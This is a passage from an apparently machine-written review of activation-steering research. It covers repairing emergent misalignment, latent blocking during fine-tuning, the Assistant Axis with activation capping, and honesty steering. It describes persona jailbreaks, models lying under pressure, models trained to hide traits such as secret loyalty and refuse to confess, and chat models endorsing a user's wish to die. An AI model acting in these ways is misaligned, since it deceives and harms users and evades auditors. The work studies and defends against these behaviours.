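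| Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 9.6 |
| Deceptive entrapment | 7.1 | 28.3 | 14.2 | 15.4 |
| **Llama**, no steering | | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| **Qwen**, no steering | | 25.4 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 4.2 | 17.9 | 14.6 |
| Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 11.7 |

The clearest mismatch is in Gemma 3, where the AI colonisation latent was the weakest of the nine that induced misalignment but the best, on average, at repairing it. In Qwen, the Machiavellian latent repaired the medical model but barely changed the legal one.

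The Gemma 2 example is weaker than it appears, because the gender latent is the "top inducer" only in the summary of results. In the detailed results, the megalomania latent induced slightly more misalignment and was also by far the best repairer. In Llama, too, the strongest inducer was the best repairer in every subject.

Within each model, the rank correlation between the latents' induction and average repair is about 0.8 in Llama, 0.6 in Gemma 2, 0.3 in Qwen and −0.2 in Gemma 3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only four to nine latents per model, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero. One Llama latent and one Gemma 2 latent have repair results that match to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. Leaving both out raises the correlations for those two models. "Predicts unreliably" would therefore be a fairer summary than "does not predict".

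Results for the two strongest Gemma 2 latents still suggest that latents can induce misalignment about equally well but differ in how well they repair it. Adding either one to the aligned model raised the log-odds of a misaligned answer by about 5.6, counting that model's zero misaligned answers out of 240 as half an answer. Subtracting the megalomania latent lowered the log-odds by 3.3 to 4.5 in the three misaligned models, while subtracting the gender latent lowered them by only 0.2 to 1.1. A floor or ceiling effect can't explain this difference, because both latents were tested in the same models, with the same starting rates.

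Weak steering might explain some of the other failures. Vetter and colleagues added latents to Qwen at strengths of 20 to 40 but subtracted them at only 5 to 25, and the Machiavellian latent had its largest effect when added at 30. In Gemma 3, they subtracted latents at strengths up to 5,500. Five latents in that model had their largest effect when added at strengths of at least 6,500, and four of those five repaired misalignment poorly when subtracted. Weak steering doesn't fit the case of the gender latent in Gemma 2, which had its largest effect when added at 150 and was subtracted at strengths up to 160.

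### Does repair require a matching mechanism?

Vetter and colleagues suggest that repair works best when a latent causes misalignment in the same way that fine-tuning did. This is plausible because any sufficiently strong bad persona can take over an aligned model, but removing one helps only if the misaligned model is using it. Suppose a model has three independent bad personas, each of which takes over 10% of the time. The model misbehaves in 27% of answers. Completely removing one of the three lowers this to 19%, while removing a fourth persona that the model never uses has no effect.

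The best independent support comes from Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned by bad medical advice and ablated the persona direction found in the model's own answers. This reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction left misalignment near 22%, and ablating the persona direction from a model trained on insecure code did not remove it either.

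Evidence on how much these directions differ is mixed. Nadaf found nearly identical shifts in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt argue that raw similarity can mislead, because activations of all kinds vary a lot along a few directions. Correcting for this lowered the similarity between the directions for bad financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected similarity between any two subjects was 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated training runs on the same insecure code. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also finds that misalignment vectors from several datasets are specific to their domains, with no single "evilness" vector.

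The results from Vetter and colleagues' own models fit the explanation less well. If a rise in activation marks the persona a model is using, subtracting the latents that rose most should reduce misalignment most. In Gemma 2's medical model, the deceptive-entrapment latent had the 13th-largest rise, but subtracting it had no effect on misalignment. Subtracting the megalomania latent, which ranked 74th, left only one misaligned answer. In Gemma 3's medical model, subtracting a latent for taboo content that ranked 6,834th cut misalignment from 35.0% to 7.5%, while subtracting one for sarcastic asides that ranked 24th cut it only to 22.5%.

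Activation rank may be a poor measure of what a model is using, as Dupré la Tour and Mossing found in GPT-4o. But without another measure, the matching explanation is circular, because the only evidence of a match is that the repair worked.

The suppressed latents are harder to explain this way. Adding a latent for polite uncertainty repaired Gemma 2's medical model almost completely without removing any particular villainous persona, so repair can't always require a match. Steering may instead work when it moves a model away from the way misaligned answers sound on these eight questions. One question asks what the model would do as ruler of the world and another offers it a wish, so subtracting a latent for megalomaniacal declarations might suppress the worst answers regardless of their cause. This is a guess, but it would explain why one latent repaired Gemma 2 in all three subjects. Testing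 the repaired models on discrimination or dangerous advice would help settle it.

### Blocking latents during training

BLOCK-EM, the training method that Ustaomeroglu and Qu published in February 2026, tries to stop the harmful shift from happening in the first place. During fine-tuning, it compares selected latents with their levels in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. It then penalises movement in the misaligned direction only:

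$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^{0})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k^{0} - z_k)^2\Big].$$

Here $z_k$ is the current level of latent $k$ and $z_k^0$ is its original level. $K^+$ contains the latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ those that fall. If a latent in $K^+$ was originally at 2, the penalty is 1 at level 3, 9 at level 5, and 0 at level 1. Training minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{block}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

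Without blocking, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice produced 40% misalignment on questions that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had not used to select latents. Blocking 20 latents cut this to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, and to 2.8% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$, where 12% of answers were incoherent. Updating only the layers up to the one with the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping coherence near normal. Blocking latents chosen from the financial model alone reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. On average, the models also kept nearly all of the bad behaviour they were trained to show in their own subject, whereas Nadaf's prevention method removed that behaviour too.

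The way they selected latents is relevant to the mismatch between induction and repair. For the main experiments, they kept only latents that induced some misalignment, then ranked these by repair alone. Ranking the shortlist only by induction performed poorly. Blocking random latents didn't help, and blocking those whose activation had changed most helped only partly.

Misalignment returned with longer training and was back to about 32% after two passes through the data at $\lambda = 3{,}000$. The penalty stayed near zero, which means the blocked latents had hardly moved in the harmful direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then replaced the model's activations at the blocked layer with the original model's as it generated each token, and the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, but along directions that the 20 latents didn't cover. A new search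 found another 20 latents there with about 60% of the steering effect of the first set. Since other directions can carry the signal, it isn't surprising that subtracting one strong inducer often fails to repair a model.

The one-sided penalty is based on two assumptions, that each latent has a harmful direction and that moving the other way is safe. The first has good support, since randomly swapping the signs made the method much weaker. Penalising only the rises or only the falls also worked less well than penalising both. To reach the final set, a $K^-$ latent had to cause some misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu subtracted it from the original Llama. So at least some suppressed latents are more than protective features, unlike the assistant latents that OpenAI described as having limited ability to misalign GPT-4o.

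There is less evidence that moving activations away from the persona direction is safe. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed them away throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment roughly doubled. BLOCK-EM doesn't apply such a push, because its penalty is zero when a latent is at its original level. In Drake and Eberstadt's larger Qwen model, full fine-tuning on insecure code moved activations slightly away from the persona direction without any steering, and only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. Secure code caused a similar shift, so the shift looks harmless, but misalignment on that test was too low to show whether it helped.

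BLOCK-EM also does not reward moving a latent past its original level in the good direction, so even a perfect result would only preserve the original model's behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest that flipping the constraint's sign might encourage desirable behaviour, but they did not test this.

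## The Assistant Axis

Whether steering can improve an aligned model depends partly on where its default persona sits among the personas it could adopt. If the assistant is already at the far end of a direction, steering it further that way may not help. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped the personas of three open-weight chat models and found the default assistant close to one end of the main dimension. It is less clear whether this is the good end, or whether the dimension continues past the assistant.

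### How 275 roles become a persona space

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.

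Models don't always take on a role when prompted to. A judge model therefore separated responses that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. For each group with at least ten responses, Lu and colleagues computed a role vector by averaging the model's middle-layer activations over all response tokens. One role could therefore yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors in total.

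They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component captures as much of the variation between role vectors as a single direction can, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. Covering 70% of the variation took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space these components span "persona space". It accounts for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and syntax.

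The first component was similar in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. The later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, for example, the second runs roughly from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

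Lu and colleagues interpret the first component as a measure of how much a persona resembles the assistant. To get a direction that captures this more reliably, they took a difference of means, which they call the Assistant Axis:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r.$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers the same questions in its default persona, $\bar h_r$ is the vector for role $r$, and $R$ is the set of fully adopted roles. The cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

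The axis is a contrastive vector, but Lu and colleagues subtract an unusually mixed set of characters, including angels, demons, pirates and accountants. The negative direction therefore points from the assistant toward an average character rather than a villain.

### The assistant near the edge

Lu and colleagues located the assistant by projecting its average activation onto each of the top ten components. They scaled each component so that the role with the lowest projection was at 0 and the role with the highest was at 1, then measured the assistant's distance from the nearer end. The largest possible distance is 0.5, the midpoint. The assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the others.

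The method doesn't guarantee this result, because the first component comes from the role vectors alone. The same measurement on the Assistant Axis would be much less informative, since that axis is defined to point toward the default assistant.

The assistant's position so close to the edge of the sampled personas would explain why steering might work better in one direction. Steering the model away from the assistant moves it through a region full of other characters, while steering it further toward the assistant soon takes it past every persona in the sample. There, the later layers may receive activations that rarely occur in normal use, and the text could degrade before the behaviour improves. This saturation would be a limit of the model itself, unlike the ceiling on a test where the model already scores perfectly.

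The Assistant's position at the edge of the range may reflect the choice of roles. A professional sprinter compared with 275 people from other occupations would be at the edge of the range for speed, but that wouldn't show that nobody can run faster. Most of the 275 roles are quite unlike an assistant, and Lu and colleagues did not set out to include improved versions of one.

Data from Lu and colleagues suggest that there is room beyond the default at the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. They projected 912,000 individual responses onto the axis, including responses to prompts for traits such as calm and methodical, and the average default response fell at about the 25th percentile. Whichever end the percentile counts from, at least a quarter of the responses lay further toward the assistant end. The edge they measured was among averages, and individual responses spread well past it.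 Those responses aren't necessarily better, since a dry technical explanation may score higher than a warm answer to a personal question.

The choice of roles also affects what the first component represents. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, applied much the same method to small Llama models, using eight deceptive roles such as spin doctor, seven honest ones such as whistleblower, and the default assistant. Their first component separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones, with the assistant close to the honest group. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses another set of personas and reports a first component that runs between a refusing persona and a frustrated one.

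Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant did not fall at either end of the first component in Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of the three main models. The abstract of the conference version of *The Assistant Axis* no longer describes the axis as the leading component of persona space.

The axis is more robust than the range. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, about as close as two runs of their own procedure were to each other. The direction therefore depends little on which roles are chosen from the original list, although a different kind of list might change it.

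### Steering toward the assistant and away from it

Lu and colleagues first tested how steering affects how readily a model adopts another identity. They gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Unsteered models often took the role while still identifying as an AI. When steered away from the assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often.

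Stronger steering in the same direction led to theatrical, mystical prose. In the role of a debugger, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter under moderate steering, and as C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code, under stronger steering. This resembles the whimsical style GPT-4o adopted when OpenAI subtracted its assistant persona latent. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar theatrical mode in Gemma 3 4B. That mode sometimes appeared without steering when users expressed strong emotions. In all these cases, models that moved away from the assistant persona were more theatrical than malicious.

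The second test used persona jailbreaks, which assign the model a harmful character and then ask a question suited to that character. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 of these, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. The rate was 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the same kinds of question without the character.

Steering toward the assistant sharply reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models usually answered the question harmlessly. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

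The small rise in refusals is consistent with measurements in two smaller models, where the Assistant Axis is nearly orthogonal to a refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports a cosine similarity between the two directions of −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Some of the improved answers seem more bland than wise. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a human trafficker and asked how it chose its targets, the steered model gave generic recruitment advice that still mentioned finding people who may be vulnerable. It no longer spoke as a criminal, but its answer didn't clearly identify what was wrong with the question.

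Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly. This may be a ceiling effect, this time at the harmful end of the scale. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds of a harmful answer by 2 in either direction. A model that starts at 88.5% would rise to 98.3% or fall to 51.0%, a gain of 10 points or a loss of 37. The ceiling is a weaker explanation for a model that starts at 65.3%, which could still rise to 93.3%. Degraded text at high steering strengths may also have lowered the measured rate.

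Yoo and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, because their starting rate was close to 50%. They combined 315 harmful requests in nine languages with a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. Before steering, Qwen3-32B gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering toward the assistant at a strength of 0.75 lowered the rate to 22.9%, while steering away from it at a strength of 0.50 raised the rate to 57.7%. These are shifts of about 1.26 and 0.27 in log-odds. Per unit of strength, steering toward the assistant had roughly three times the effect.

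That ratio is approximate, because the effect of steering may not grow in proportion to its strength and the average covers very different languages. In Chinese, for instance, the unsteered model gave no answers in the most harmful category. But the asymmetry is probably real, and a ceiling on the score can't easily explain it.

One plausible reason is that the jailbreak has already moved the model away from the assistant, so steering it further away largely repeats the prompt's effect, while steering it back undoes that effect. If so, the result is consistent with saturation at the other end of the axis, where steering toward the assistant would have little effect on a model already in its default persona.

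It also means that the large reductions are a form of re-alignment, though a prompt caused the misbehaviour instead of fine-tuning. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, and steering would have to lower that rate to improve on the baseline. Lu and colleagues report no steering results for questions asked without a jailbreak.

Base models have had no chat training, so steering toward the assistant may have more room to change their output. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the corresponding base models, and had them complete phrases such as "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant produced more descriptions of friendly, kind and helpful people, and more jobs such as therapist and consultant. The good end of the axis is therefore associated with some positive traits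 even before chat training, although these completions are self-descriptions, which are much easier to produce than kind behavior.

### Activation capping

Anthropic warns that constant steering toward the assistant could harm a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method, activation capping:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies should have length 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the activation's component along the axis is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the component is below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$, so the "cap" is a lower limit on the component.

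In a two-dimensional example, let $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$:

| Activation before | After capping at 2 | After constant steering by +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 4), far from the assistant | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (1.8, 4), slightly low | (2, 4) | (3.3, 4) |
| (3, 4), above the threshold | (3, 4) | (4.5, 4) |

Both methods give the same result for the first activation, but only constant steering moves the third one further out. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering also uses a threshold to determine when to intervene.

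To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the 912,000 projections. The 25th percentile best balanced reducing harmful answers against preserving abilities. The average default response also lies roughly there, so capping raises an activation that falls below $\tau$ only as far as the assistant's typical position. It probably also slightly shifts a fair number of ordinary responses, since many of them must fall below the average.

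Capping one layer had little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several at once: 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With the best settings, harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. These results may slightly overstate how well capping works, because the team chose the settings using the same tests.

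A 60% reduction is large, but even from the lowest unsteered rate of 65.3%, it would leave about 26% of answers harmful, many times the rate without a jailbreak. A few settings slightly improved scores on some ability tests. That would count as a gain above baseline in ability, though not in alignment, and small gains are easy to find by chance when you try many settings.

Capping can also help when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked each model's position along the axis. It stayed near the assistant in conversations about coding, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, and in another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to die. When they replayed these conversations with capping, Qwen answered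 with appropriate caution, and Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested seeking contact with other people. These individual examples don't show how often capping would succeed.

The right threshold also depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's default state in 31 languages with a threshold based on English. Only the English default lay above it, and the defaults in languages with little text on the web tended to lie furthest below. Capping at the English threshold would therefore change the model's normal behaviour in the other 30 languages.

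The assistant's position near the edge has been shown only for English prompts. In Swahili, for example, the default starts further from the English assistant end. That gives more headroom, so steering toward that end might improve normal behaviour. Yoo and colleagues tested steering only under a jailbreak, which leaves this open.

### Angels, demons and the meaning of the axis

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues shows that the Assistant Axis is not a scale from bad to good, even though steering toward the assistant has mostly reduced harm so far. They began 2,750 conversations by assigning the model one of the 275 roles and asking an unrelated question. They recorded where its first answer fell on the axis, then followed up with each of 440 harmful questions.

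The further a model was from the assistant, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Models close to the assistant very rarely gave harmful answers, while the rate for models far from it depended heavily on the role.

The angel and the demon are the clearest example that the axis measures how far a model has departed from its usual role. They lie at similar distances from the assistant, though they would be at opposite ends of a scale of goodness. The angel's prompt describes a celestial guardian of pure benevolence, while the demon gave harmful answers more often. Both are far from the assistant because neither sounds like a consultant or a reviewer.

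Leaving the assistant role removes a fairly reliable protection against harm, but how the model then behaves depends on the character it adopts. Moving further into the assistant role need not make the model kinder or more honest, and a model playing an angel would become less like one. The experiment counted only harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether the angel behaved better than the assistant in other ways.

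The assistant's position near the edge therefore limits, at most, how much more assistant-like the model can become. On the other leading components, the assistant sits well inside the range, with room to move in both directions. Qwen's third component, for example, runs from caregivers, counsellors and healers to hackers, spies and saboteurs. Lu and colleagues tentatively label it empathetic to blunt, but they did not steer along it.

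## Honesty and compassion directions

Most tests described above left an aligned model almost no room to improve. Tests of honesty under pressure do leave room, because ordinary chat models lie fairly often when a prompt gives them a reason to. Herbster and colleagues found that steering can greatly reduce this lying, which is the clearest evidence so far that steering can improve a model beyond its normal behaviour. There is much less evidence that steering improves models in other ways.

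### Fitting the directions

The team used two open-weight chat models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. For the honesty direction, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts, identical except for a closing instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The models answered under both prompts, and an answer that left out the mistake counted as dishonest. For the compassion direction, the models answered 50 emotionally difficult messages under prompts that asked for either compassion or dismissiveness.

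Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each response, as in the usual contrastive method. But instead of subtracting one group's mean from the other's, they trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the two groups apart. For an averaged activation $e$, it estimates

$$P(\text{honest} \mid e) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot e + b))},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The steering direction is $\hat v = w/\lVert w\rVert$, which has length 1, and a token's position along it is $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$. The classifier gives even odds where $w\cdot e + b = 0$, so the boundary between honest and dishonest lies at

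$$m = -\frac{b}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

In Llama, the classifier's direction is almost the same as an ordinary contrastive vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion. The classifier's main benefit is therefore the boundary, which a difference of means doesn't provide.

The team steered only toward the good traits, so their results can't show whether steering away from those traits with equal strength would have an equal effect.

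### Three ways to steer

Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average positions of the good and bad responses along the direction, and $\sigma^+$ the standard deviation of the good ones. The simplest method, uniform addition, moves every token by a multiple of the gap between the averages:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\,\hat v.$$

The other two are projection-aware, which means that they check a token's position first and act only if $\rho < m$. One shifts the token to a fixed target among or beyond the good responses:

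$$h' = h + (\mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+ - \rho)\,\hat v.$$

The other reflects it across the boundary, so that a token further on the wrong side moves further:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v.$$

Activation capping also acts only below a threshold, but it stops at the threshold, whereas these methods go past it.

Suppose honest responses average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest ones average −1, and the boundary is at 1. A token at 0 is then on the dishonest side. Uniform addition with $\alpha = 1$ adds the gap of 4 between the averages, which moves the token to 4. The target method with $\alpha = 2$ also moves it to 4, because the target is 3 + 2 × 0.5. Reflection with $\alpha = 1$ moves it to 2, its mirror image across the boundary, and with $\alpha = 2$ moves it twice as far, to 4. A token already at 3 would move to 7 under uniform addition but stay at 3 under the other two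 methods.

The best honesty settings for Llama were much stronger than these. Uniform addition used four times the gap, and the target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. This distance is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is for averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens.

### Repair under malicious prompts

The main experiment gave each model a malicious system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes or to be cold toward people in distress. A judge model gave the answers to new scenarios separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each method, the team picked the layer and strength with the best trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence.

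| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama compassion | Qwen honesty | Qwen compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Malicious prompt, uniform addition | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Malicious prompt, shift to target | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Malicious prompt, reflection | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

Re-alignment through steering was incomplete. It closed 81% to 95% of the gap in compassion, but only 37% to 78% of the gap in honesty.

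If the malicious prompt only moved activations along the honesty direction, adding the gap once should have cancelled its effect. Adding four times the gap still left Llama 18 points short, so the prompt must also affect the model in other ways. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response tokens, Llama's honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the recovery in honesty therefore seems to come from weakening the malicious instruction while the model processes the prompt, which is also how the team explains the difference.

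The compassion test could have detected a rise above the model's usual level. The model scored 81 even when prompted to be compassionate, and scores above 80 on the judge's scale are for exceptional empathy. But the team measured steering's effect on compassion only under malicious prompts, so the study doesn't show whether steering can make a model kinder than usual without such a prompt.

Non-toxicity was added later as a third trait, using a prompt that told the model to insult people. On Qwen, reflection raised the non-toxicity score from 20.8 to 93.3, slightly above the 91.6 of the model with a good prompt. Since the difference is 1.7 points on 42 test prompts, I would conclude that reflection fully reversed the effect of the insulting prompt, but not that it did better than the good prompt.

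### What steering costs

Strong steering also damaged the models' general abilities. The table gives Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, at the settings chosen above.

| Steering toward | Unsteered | Uniform addition | Shift to target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Compassion | 82.2% | about 75% | 78.3% | 82.1% |

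Honesty steering harmed open-ended answers more. A judge compared Llama's answers with and without steering, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss in quality. The steered answers won only about 9% of the time under uniform addition or the target method, and about 42% under reflection.

The target method did so badly in Llama because neutral text, such as exam answers, lies near or below the boundary, which the team had fitted to confessions and cover-ups. In the numerical example, a neutral token at 0.9 is just under the boundary of 1. The target method moves it to 4, while reflection with $\alpha = 2$ moves it to 1.3. The problem didn't recur in Qwen, where honesty steering with the target method lowered the MMLU score by about 0.6 points.

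Llama's neutral text isn't dishonest, so the boundary can't be a general test for lying. The boundary's position suggests that Llama's ordinary state is some way from the honest end of this direction, whereas on the Assistant Axis the default persona is already close to the edge of the sampled characters.

Herbster and colleagues also tested steering in longer conversations, where a steered model talked to an unsteered copy of itself for five turns in the honesty scenarios and ten in the compassion ones. All three methods kept the trait high throughout. Uniform addition caused the most repetition, both within answers and from one turn to the next, and reflection caused the least. When uniform addition was used to steer compassion, about 18% of the four-word sequences within an answer were repeats by the ninth turn, up from about 4% at the start, and the answers also became less coherent.

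### The gain on MASK

The best evidence of a gain above baseline comes from MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. It elicits the model's belief with a neutral prompt, then applies pressure to say something false and checks whether the model contradicts that belief. A model with a false belief can still score as honest, so steering can't raise the score just by making the model better informed.

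On MASK, unsteered Llama was honest 53.6% of the time. The target method raised this to 81.2%, uniform addition to 77.1% and reflection to 75.5%. Qwen's rate rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The team chose its settings on its own scenarios, not on MASK, so tuning to the test doesn't explain these gains. The gains were largest when the model was lying about known or provided facts, and smaller for statistics.

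Llama could gain 27.6 points on MASK because its starting score was well below the maximum. The same shift in log-odds would have added only about 1.5 points to a model already honest 98% of the time. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that most leading models of the time did well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure, and that larger models were more accurate without being more honest.

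Some of the 27.6-point gain may reflect lost ability, because the target method clearly harmed Llama's answers, and a model that follows instructions poorly may also fail to follow an instruction to lie. But most of the improvement is probably real, since reflection gained 21.9 points with much less damage, and the target method gained 15.2 points on Qwen with almost no loss on MMLU.

The steered model goes past normal behaviour when compared with the normal model under the same pressure, since it is far more honest. But MASK defines a lie as a departure from what the model says without pressure, so even a perfect score would only mean that the model's answers under pressure match those it gives without pressure. In that respect, the gain resembles the recovery from persona jailbreaks along the Assistant Axis.

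### Past the aligned model, but only in honesty

The emergent misalignment experiment avoids part of this problem because it compares a repaired model with the original under identical pressure. The repaired model is a Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It became more honest than the original when the team steered it with the original's honesty vector. Both selective methods brought its honesty within two points of what they achieved on a Llama model that had not been misaligned. Steering seems to bring the two models to about the same level of honesty regardless of where they start.

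General alignment recovered much less:

| Measure | Original model | Misaligned model | Shift to target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misalignment rate | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score (0–100) | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

The average alignment score recovered less than a third of what it had lost. An honesty vector that improved character in general should have recovered more. The misaligned model may simply have become more candid about its bad views and bad advice. However, the misalignment rate also fell modestly, which suggests that honesty and general alignment overlap somewhat.

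Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment doesn't rotate the honesty direction. Their result shows that the old direction still works in the misaligned model, which is more useful to know in practice. But it could work even if the honesty direction had rotated partway. Showing that there was no rotation would require fitting a new direction in the misaligned model and comparing the two.

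### Honest impostors and hidden behaviours

Two further tests measured honesty in settings very different from the training scenarios. The first was a text version of Among Us, a game in which impostors hide their identity while trying to defeat the other players, called crewmates. The team steered the two impostors toward honesty and did not steer the crewmates. Crewmates won 95% of games with the target method and 80% with reflection, up from 49%.

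The team excluded uniform addition from this test so that poor play wouldn't be mistaken for honesty. They reported no measurable capability loss from the other two methods, which is roughly true of reflection, but the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. The 80% figure is therefore the safer estimate. The improvement also appeared in Qwen, where the target method did little damage to capabilities.

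An impostor that gives itself away is more honest, but it isn't clearly better behaved, because lying is part of the role and all the players know that some of them will lie. The result also doesn't show that steered impostors became less willing to harm crewmates. The experiment measured who won, and an impostor could announce its plans, carry them out, and still lose because the other players vote it out.

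The second test used models with hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 concerning traits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An investigator language model questions each version and then makes ten guesses about its trait. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

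In tests by Herbster and colleagues, the investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of audits when its tools included honesty steering, and in 42% to 44% without steering. All the models tested had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found such models the easiest to audit. On models of this kind, a tool that samples many raw text completions, without access to activations, had already reached success rates of 82.6% to 86.6%. The sampling tool's advantage mostly disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. Nobody has shown that the new honesty vector does better on those models.

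Herbster and colleagues call their result a confession rate at one point, but the score measures whether the investigator identifies the behaviour, not whether the behaviour stops. A confession is very useful to an auditor, but a model can reveal a secret loyalty and still act on it as much as before.

The team didn't test whether steering an ordinary aligned model toward one virtue improved unrelated ones. For example, they didn't check whether honesty steering made it more compassionate or fair, or whether compassion steering made it more honest. Their closest test of broader effects was the misalignment rate in the fine-tuned model, where steering helped only partially. They also cite work showing that steering one trait often changes others unintentionally, so we can't assume that other virtues would improve.

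### Can honesty be steered?

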